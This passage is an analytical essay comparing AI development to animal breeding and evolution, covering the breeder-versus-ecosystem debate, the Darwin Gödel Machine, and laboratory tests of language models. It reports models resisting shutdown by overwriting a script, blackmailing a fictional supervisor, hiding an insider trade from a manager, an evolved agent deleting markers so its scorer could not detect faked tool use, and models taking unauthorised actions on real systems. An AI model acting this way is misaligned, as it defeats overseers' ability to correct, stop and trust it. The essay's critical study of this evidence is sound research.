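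Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if the control failed. They expect that AI systems would fight for survival and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They illustrate this with Robotic Park, an imaginary walled jungle where millions of robots battle for control of the factory that builds them.

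They add that an AI outside human control might still not undergo blind selection, because it could plan its own successors. The AI's aims would then replace the breeder's, and whether that was good for humans would depend on what those aims were.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They say that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very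 simple systems such as Tierra.

This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is. Boudry replied in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a PNAS commentary in July, arguing that AI is still thoroughly domesticated.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that bans also do harm, citing people who died from air pollution because their countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. He allows that the principle may be sound where the damage would be catastrophic and permanent. In such cases it could justify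 acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show which traits selection will favour.

### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry quotes the April paper's objection that he and Friederich had assumed central control. Anyone can download an AI model with published weights, change it and share the result. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

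Boudry replies that animal breeding was never centralised either. Thousands of people, many without any plan, produced the medieval dog breeds and crop varieties. If AI users want different things, he thinks, their models are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. He accepts that some users will breed harmful models, but he attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution, as with cigarettes, which their makers designed to be addictive.

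Boudry is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. But their preferences cancel out only on traits they disagree about. Suppose ten communities adapt the same model. Five prefer blunt answers and five prefer polite ones, so neither style becomes more common overall. Nobody wants versions that are awkward to uninstall, but in all ten communities these versions leave 5% more copies in each round because some users give up trying to remove them. If they start as 10% of all copies, they will be about 23% after twenty rounds.

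Central control would make it easier to notice and correct such a trend, but a developer gives up that control by publishing a model's weights. Dog breeding is only partly under central control, since a kennel club can refuse to register a dog but can't stop its owner from breeding it.

### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on human control, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species. The same contrast appears in a figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. According to the caption, selection on benchmark scores may weaken both control and alignment.

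Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster without having become harder to control. This shows that skill can grow without a wish to escape. But an agent that writes software and uses the internet has far more ways to resist its owners than a program that only chooses chess moves. The chess example would be more relevant if such agents also stayed easy to control as they improved.

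The news release says that selection for intelligence will make AI both more able and more likely to deceive humans. Greater ability is a reasonable prediction, but a higher probability also requires a motive or some advantage from deception. The release's own example of rabies, a virus that manipulates mammals without any intelligence, undermines its emphasis on intelligence. Rabies is good evidence that a simple system can be dangerous, and it suggests that an AI's opportunities to spread may matter as much as its intelligence.

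The description of animal breeding is also incomplete, because people have often selected directly for animals that are easier to control.

### The Russian foxes

The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1959 in Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and graded its response. They let only the tamest foxes breed, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The top grade, "elite", was for pups that sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking people. By the tenth generation 18% of pups were elite, by the twentieth 35%, and by the time Trut wrote, 70–80%. The researchers also bred another line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became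 more aggressive.

The two fox lines are strong evidence that breeders can change an animal's attitude to humans in either direction within decades. Many writers have made the stronger claims that the experiment turned wild foxes into something like dogs, and that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Long before Belyaev started, some Canadian farm foxes were friendly to people and some had white patches. Trut had also acknowledged that the founding foxes were tamer than wild ones. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly a wild animal becomes tame, and it is weak evidence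 that breeding for tameness also produces the other traits.

The rise in the share of elite pups still stands despite the critique, because the experimenters measured it under selection that they controlled. But the critique weakens any hope that selecting an AI model for one agreeable trait will bring a whole set of others, so a developer who wants honesty as well as politeness should select for both.

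A fox also does not know that breeders will use its response to a hand to decide whether it has pups. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, so a friendly response from a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Judging by outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by what it does in tests, without understanding how it works. Such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

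Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already compared AI development to this older kind of engineering, and they admitted that breeding sometimes failed. Some new varieties of potato, for example, turned out to be poisonous.

Breeding shows that people can produce useful animals and crops without understanding them. But a farmer who grew a poisonous potato usually put only a few people at risk, whereas a company may run millions of copies of a model within days of releasing it. Suppose the company runs 1,000 tests without a dangerous failure. At a 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, about 3,000 would end in dangerous failures at that rate. Developers can at least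 inspect and edit a model's weights, which traditional breeders could not do with genes, but developers understand only part of what they find.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry regards the apparent deception in current models as imitation of human text. He also says that a released model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives anyone, which is too strong, because a model that hides its mistakes may keep customers who can't check its work. His better argument is that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, which would make deception a disadvantage whenever companies discover it.

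### Muir's hens

Even breeders who can see everything relevant may measure the wrong thing. Hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes to death. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing aggressive ones, because a hen can lay more by keeping her cage-mates away from the food, and her egg count doesn't include the eggs they fail to lay as a result.

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding from whole cages instead. He housed hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. He published the results in 1996 in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*:

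| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per 100 days alive | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Hens in the fourth generation died at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third.

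Muir's 1996 experiment compared group-selected hens with unselected ones. It did not include the second line that popular accounts often describe, in which Muir bred from the best individual layers and the hens supposedly killed one another. The evidence about individual selection comes mainly from commercial hens, which companies had bred largely for their individual output. J. V. Craig and Muir reported in a companion paper that far more commercial hens than group-selected hens died from pecking when they shared cages with their beaks intact. The commercial hens had different ancestors, so this comparison is less conclusive than an experiment with two lines from the same stock.

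Muir selected whole groups of hens, and the members of each group were relatives. Either feature could reduce aggression. The experiment with signalling robots tested the two separately, and either was enough to prevent deceptive signals. The hens add evidence from real animals that changing what the breeder measures can sharply reduce harm within a few generations.

A company that ranks its coding agents by how many tasks each one finishes could make the egg farmer's mistake, because an agent might finish more by taking computing time from the others or leaving them its errors to fix. Scoring the whole team would remove that advantage. But Muir's cage scores worked because a dead hen lays no eggs, so harm to any hen lowered the score. A team's score would reflect harm to customers only if the company counted it.

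### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine still breeding?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe several systems as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. According to Boudry, the most innovative of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which AI agents rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent built around a language model. The model's weights never changed, but the software around it evolved, including the agent's tools for editing files and its routine for checking its work.

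In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well on programming tests and have had few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests this new agent and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

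After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first. On a second set, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that always modified the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, and it did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have lost that line.

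Boudry considers this breeding, because humans chose the tests, and the tests largely decide which agents reproduce. The design supports him, since the agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and they run in a sandbox with strict time limits. Humans don't approve each new agent, but they are still selecting, just as a farmer selects sheep by building a gate that lets only large ones into the breeding pen.

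Selecting agents the way a breeder selects animals didn't prevent cheating. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected for agents that would stop the language model from claiming, as it sometimes did, that it had used a tool when it hadn't. The agents' software inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool, so the scoring program treated markers in the model's own writing as evidence of faked tool use. One line of agents reached a perfect score after only two modifications, by removing the code that inserted the markers. The model could still invent tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. A breeder who looked only at the scores would have chosen an agent from this line over another that scored 1.67 out of 2 but had made some real progress.

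Later systems give agents more control. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions of them, but keeps the archive and the branching search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, an idea similar to Harris's lineage exponent. The survey also describes an agent that changes its own tools while it works. A system would become feral if its agents could decide where and how often to copy themselves and people could no longer stop them. None of these changes alone makes a system feral.

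Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself
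- what selects among the versions, such as test scores, sales or the ability to evade removal
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine would score highly on the first three, even though humans firmly control it. The list is therefore more useful for identifying systems that can evolve than for determining who controls them. Rana and Singh's proposed conditions for release come closer to testing control. For example, an agent mustn't acquire cloud computers by itself, and its developers must be able to revoke it and show in tests that it shuts down when told to.

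### What feral AI might do

Müller and colleagues think the step from breeding to an ecosystem may be short. In their reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers, though they accept that this ability didn't evolve. They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population selects for individuals that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

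This could happen quickly. Suppose a security program deletes 99% of ordinary copies of a feral AI but only 90% of a rare variant, which starts as one copy in a thousand. After one sweep, the variant is about 1% of the survivors. If both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, it is 9% after the second and half of the population after the third. The argument requires the variant to exist and to pass on its ability to hide. Deleting every copy would also end the process, as vaccination did with smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated.

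Boudry accepts that some AI will probably go feral one day and be hard to stamp out, but he doesn't think it would end the world. He regards computer viruses as the closest comparison. Virus makers and antivirus companies have outwitted each other in turn for decades, and neither side has won for good.

But computer viruses have rarely evolved. He and Friederich say in their own paper that most of them copy themselves without variation, and Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, describes viruses and worms as incapable of evolution. People wrote most of the improvements. The record therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but it is little evidence about a population of programs that improves without human programmers.

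The same fact counts against assuming that any AI able to copy itself will evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze searched three billion random instruction sequences in a simulated world and found 170 that could replicate. Most of these could evolve, but some could not.

Boudry also finds it reassuring that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely kill all their prey. The test applied to the lion comparison applies here too. A parasite that depends on a single host species spreads more slowly as its hosts become scarce, so it usually declines before the last one dies. Feral AI would depend on computers and electricity. As long as people have to maintain these, an AI that harmed too many people would also harm itself. If machines could do the maintenance, harming people would not limit the AI the way a shortage of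 hosts limits a parasite.

Parasites with several host species are more dangerous to each of them. The chytrid fungus has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can survive in species that tolerate it while it kills off the others. A parasite can also do terrible damage without driving its host to extinction, as in the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the people in Europe.

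As one exception, Boudry himself mentions that early humans hunted several large animal species to extinction. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI because domesticated AIs would side with us against feral ones, while the mammoths had no such allies. That is a reasonable hope if the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and remain under human control, but the examples of parasites and predators don't show that these conditions will hold.

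He also says that viruses often become less lethal over time. This happens when killing the host quickly gives a virus less time to spread. Rabies, which spreads through the bites of dying animals, still kills almost every person who develops symptoms. By the same logic, selection would discourage a feral program from crashing the computers it runs on, but not from quietly emptying their owners' bank accounts.

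A reader of Boudry's essay found a different reason for hope in feral dogs, which descend from animals that people bred to be friendly and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. AI that escaped human control would likewise start with the habits its developers gave it. How long those habits lasted would depend on how they affected the AI's chances of being copied. Politeness might last a long time, but a willingness to shut down on request would probably be among the first to disappear, because the copies that complied would leave no descendants.

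## Laboratory tests of language models

Some language models have failed to shut down on request in laboratory tests, although nobody bred them to resist. Others have blackmailed or lied to a fictional manager. Most of these tests examine a finished model, which gains no extra copies by resisting. They can therefore show whether a trait known from living things has reached AI by some route other than selection, but not what selection favours. Even so, people who expect AI to behave like an evolved creature often treat the results as confirmation. A few experiments do apply selection, by training models to win customers, votes or attention.

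### Refusing to shut down

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of this kind. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model fetched the next problem by running a command. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, as some did after overwriting the script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (all from 2025), resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

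Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when they said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

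A model might resist shutdown because it has a survival drive, because its task is unfinished, or because it is imitating familiar stories about rebellious machines. It might also be confused about whether the task or the shutdown warning has priority, since the two conflict. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list similar explanations. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

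Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models for resistance to shutdown. The resistance disappeared when they told the models how to shut down, which was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

A model with a drive to survive should resist harder when it learns that someone is about to wipe it. A model acting out a story about a rebellious machine should too, because the threat makes the situation more like one. The results therefore point to confusion, perhaps combined with a trained habit of finishing tasks. They come from three models and one kind of task, so they don't rule out a survival drive in other models or settings.

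Thorstad thinks the results for most of the thirteen models are evidence against widespread resistance, and adds that no model in the test was about to cause serious harm. A model that gave human welfare some weight might behave differently if continuing would cause a catastrophe. But two of the models that Thorstad counts as reassuring resisted about nine times in ten until someone gave them a clear instruction. In an emergency, an operator may not have time to word the request carefully.

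### Blackmail and a hidden trade

In the best-known test, Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model a set of fictional emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, reports that models from across the industry sometimes took similarly bad actions in such scenarios.

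Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out ways of reaching the model's goal other than blackmail and put the model under strong pressure. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). An exercise designed for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but the rate of blackmail in it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

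The model's written reasoning suggests that blackmail was a means to an end. In one version, its instructions were to serve American interests, and it wrote that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so. On this account, it would have had no reason to resist being replaced by a successor that would serve those interests equally well.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to that answer, but their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may therefore learn less about models' motives from their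 written reasoning as models improve.

Another fictional scenario tested deception. A model managed a share portfolio for a struggling company, and an employee gave it an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, after writing in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using inside information. The researchers presented this as proof that such behaviour exists, and drew no conclusion about how often it would happen in practice.

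### The ape-language comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI to have. The researchers think that work on scheming is repeating a mistake made in the ape studies.

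A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people concluded that she had invented a name for it. But she may have made the two signs separately because she saw both water and a bird. Nobody had worked out how often impressive pairs of signs would turn up by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to do better with a chimp named Nim Chimpsky, and recorded every session. The recordings showed trainers unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Nim had probably learned that signing energetically brought food sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

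Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in some AI studies, such as relying on striking anecdotes and lacking control experiments. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and it did, which might show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

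They also suggest a control for the shutdown tests, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown results may show only how models handle conflicting instructions, rather than a threat to humanity.

The comparison with apes has limits, because Nim never mastered the structure of language, while today's models can write a threatening email or conceal a trade. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to do something from its propensity to do it, and their criticism mostly concerns propensity. They also take the danger of scheming seriously and think it is possible in principle, because training on a badly specified reward can produce unwanted behaviour and human writing is full of schemes that a model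 could copy.

In their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues tested two "probes", simple programs that read a model's internal activity and are supposed to detect deception. The probes often reported deception in honest material, such as open sarcasm or an actor's deceptive lines that the model had merely repeated. The researchers also rescored a fixed set of answers from models whose further training might have made them misbehave. Between 3.7% and 12.9% of the answers counted as misaligned, depending on which AI model judged them and which cutoff was used. A threefold difference between two published studies could therefore come entirely from the scoring.

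### Imitation of human text

Most of these tests used fictional scenarios, so an obvious possible explanation for the models' behaviour is that they were imitating human text, which Drexler calls the "mimicry channel". Natural selection gave our ancestors a fear of death and a talent for lying, and people then wrote a great deal about both. To predict this writing well, a model has to learn how frightened or dishonest people behave.

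Some human examples are therefore relevant to AI. An argument from lions needs a pressure on AI that resembles the pressure on lions. An argument from imitation doesn't need a similar pressure, because human behaviour is among the causes of a language model's behaviour. But a model can imitate human behaviour without sharing the purpose behind it.

Models can pick up good traits as well as bad ones this way, since people also write about honesty, loyalty and self-sacrifice. This gives no general reason to expect a model to be either selfish or kind. Its behaviour should vary with context, because it has learned how many different characters act, and developers should be able to alter that behaviour by changing the text it is given.

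Kutasov and colleagues tested both predictions. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when it was. A wild animal's fear of death, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. The Sugarscape agents' behaviour also depended on context, as reminding GPT-4o that it was in a game seemed to make it less violent.

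Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pre-training, largely from science fiction, about how an AI would act. A simpler explanation for the effect of the name is that Anthropic's safety training concerns a character called Claude, so another name may just be a weaker reminder of that training. The behaviour would still depend on context, but it needn't come from science fiction.

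To test how training text affects behaviour, researchers trained a model on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model made harmful choices less often. Training on a larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

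A remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning probably hadn't encouraged the blackmail, partly because misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model that hadn't read the new documents. But that training used exercises designed to make the model harmless, so the decline is little evidence about the effects of training a model to finish long coding tasks.

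### Does better training carry over?

If bad behaviour in these tests comes from imitation, teaching the model a better example might seem enough. Kutasov and colleagues found that it depends on what the example contains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and measured how often it then chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Further training | Average rate of harmful choices |
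|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the improved training | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the AI faces no temptation itself, so they looked much less like the test. Their success suggests that the model learned something more general than "don't blackmail in this situation". The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no further training.

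Training on situations close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of audits, so it partly hid a problem that it hadn't solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Similarly, breeding Belyaev's foxes for tameness didn't reliably give them other pleasant traits.

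Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over from advice to action in a few fictional scenarios. They didn't claim it would carry over everywhere, and they warned that a score of zero on their tests didn't guarantee safety.

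Biological drives are a poor analogy for either result. Drexler is right that developers can change behaviour a model has learned from text, at least in tests. But a habit that varies with context can be hard to remove completely, because developers have to find the contexts where it appears.

### Harm without a selfish motive

Boudry doesn't think that models in these tests deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic another animal has no intentions, but its genes leave more copies if the trick works. He thinks a language model has nothing comparable to gain, so he describes its lies as only the appearance of deception, just as its declarations of love are only the appearance of romance. He allows that the appearance itself can be worrying, noting that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone.

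That concession matters more for safety than the distinction it qualifies, because a victim of blackmail suffers the same harm whatever the model's motive.

Gupta and colleagues make room for this in their proposed standards of evidence. They separate three kinds of claim:

- Behavioural: under stated conditions, a model does something at a certain rate.
- Functional: the behaviour reliably causes some effect that matters for safety, in realistic conditions and across reasonable variations.
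- Causal: the behaviour has a particular cause, such as a goal, a prompt or a piece of training.

A functional claim needs evidence from more than a single vivid scenario, but it doesn't need evidence about intent. To show that a model misleads people, researchers normally have to test it on people. Gupta and colleagues object when a study describes behavioural evidence with words like "self-preservation" that imply a cause.

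Critics of such standards argue that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels for years. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Governments could still act on uncertain evidence under their standards, which concern how confidently researchers describe a result.

Some of the harm is now real. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and an outside firm's faulty set-up let them reach the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's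 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

That explanation doesn't require a survival drive or any other form of selfishness. These incidents are good evidence that capable agents can do real damage, but they don't give much reason to think those agents have motives like a lion's.

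### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competition affects language models by rewarding two of them for winning. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, small models whose weights are public. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

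For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini read both and each chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of them preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each task.

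The paper's abstract pairs some gains with increases in false content from a different training run. The table below shows each gain with the change in false content from the same run, and covers the version in which models learned from the audience's thoughts. A trained model no better than its original would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | What the checks counted | Before training | After training |
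|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%. That is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large to put down to chance. Misleading sales pitches from Llama rose only from about 23 to 27, which could easily be due to chance. Populist language in campaign statements was already common, and it rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts also became slightly more common, but stayed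 below 2%.

Llama's social media posts, however, became more popular while containing fewer added figures, so winning attention doesn't always favour false content.

The automated checks were also rather crude. They counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, so they would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss a false statement without a number. One post gave the death toll in a bombing as 80, while the news report gave it as "at least 78". A pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The case might have been silicone, but the model had no basis for telling customers so.

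Changing the audience also changed the results. The first audience consisted of short character sketches, one of them based on Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and populist language and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. But added figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts declined slightly. Both versions had the same competition, so the difference must come from the audience's preferences or from chance.

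Human volunteers also preferred the trained model's work, choosing it 520 times out of 925 (56.2%) when El and Zou showed them pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after sales training. The significance test treats these as 925 independent choices, but they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than it looks. The choices also don't show whether the volunteers preferred the misleading descriptions to the honest ones.

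The audience in the experiment judged each message by its words alone, and nobody received, returned or reviewed the goods. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The experiment therefore tests competition when customers can't check what they read, which is the condition most favourable to misleading sellers.

In Sober's terms, there was selection for messages that the audience liked and selection of whatever came with them. False claims may have attracted customers directly, or they may have accompanied a livelier and more specific style. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from a winning pitch, keeping its style, and checking whether it still won.

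The trait that spread was an ability to appeal to an audience, and "selfish" describes it poorly. El and Zou measured no motives, so their results don't support the word in its ordinary sense. In the strict biological sense, a selfish trait lowers someone else's expected number of offspring, whereas a misled customer loses money. Hendrycks's looser definition, spreading at the expense of others, fits a false claim that wins a sale but not an honest pitch that wins because it is better written. El and Zou found that more than 97% of the trained models' sales pitches were not misleading.

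People also decided which competitions could take place. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

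## AI models in use: what gets copied and why

*Moloch's Bargain* used software to simulate nearly all of its customers and voters. Models in use have real customers, and some of those customers' choices leave records. The records can show which models and traits became more common, but they are weaker evidence of why, because nobody can rerun the same market under different rules.

### Model families on Hugging Face

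Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models for others to download. Anyone who adapts a model can publish the result as a new one, so the models form families. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models. They traced descent using tags that name the model each new one was adapted from.

According to the tags, one IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned, meaning trained further, and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly forty generations deep. The tags omit unrecorded relationships, and different sizes of the same company's model often count as separate families.

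Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the text that the site stores about each model, such as its licence, languages and task, rather than the model's weights. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models paired at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each offspring changes two of its parent's twenty traits at random, it differs from the parent in two traits, but two siblings usually differ from each other in about four. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same way.

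Several traits did change in a consistent direction:

- Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones. Some changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
- Original models often listed many languages, while their descendants listed fewer, and increasingly only English.
- Documentation shrank. A parent's description was about twice as long as its offspring's on average, and about 30% of adapted models had descriptions that included a phrase such as "automatically generated".

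Inheritance on the site differs from inheritance in animals. Developers make many of the changes on purpose, and they can change a model's licence by typing a different word, without changing the model itself. A model can also have several parents if developers merge models, though this is still rare.

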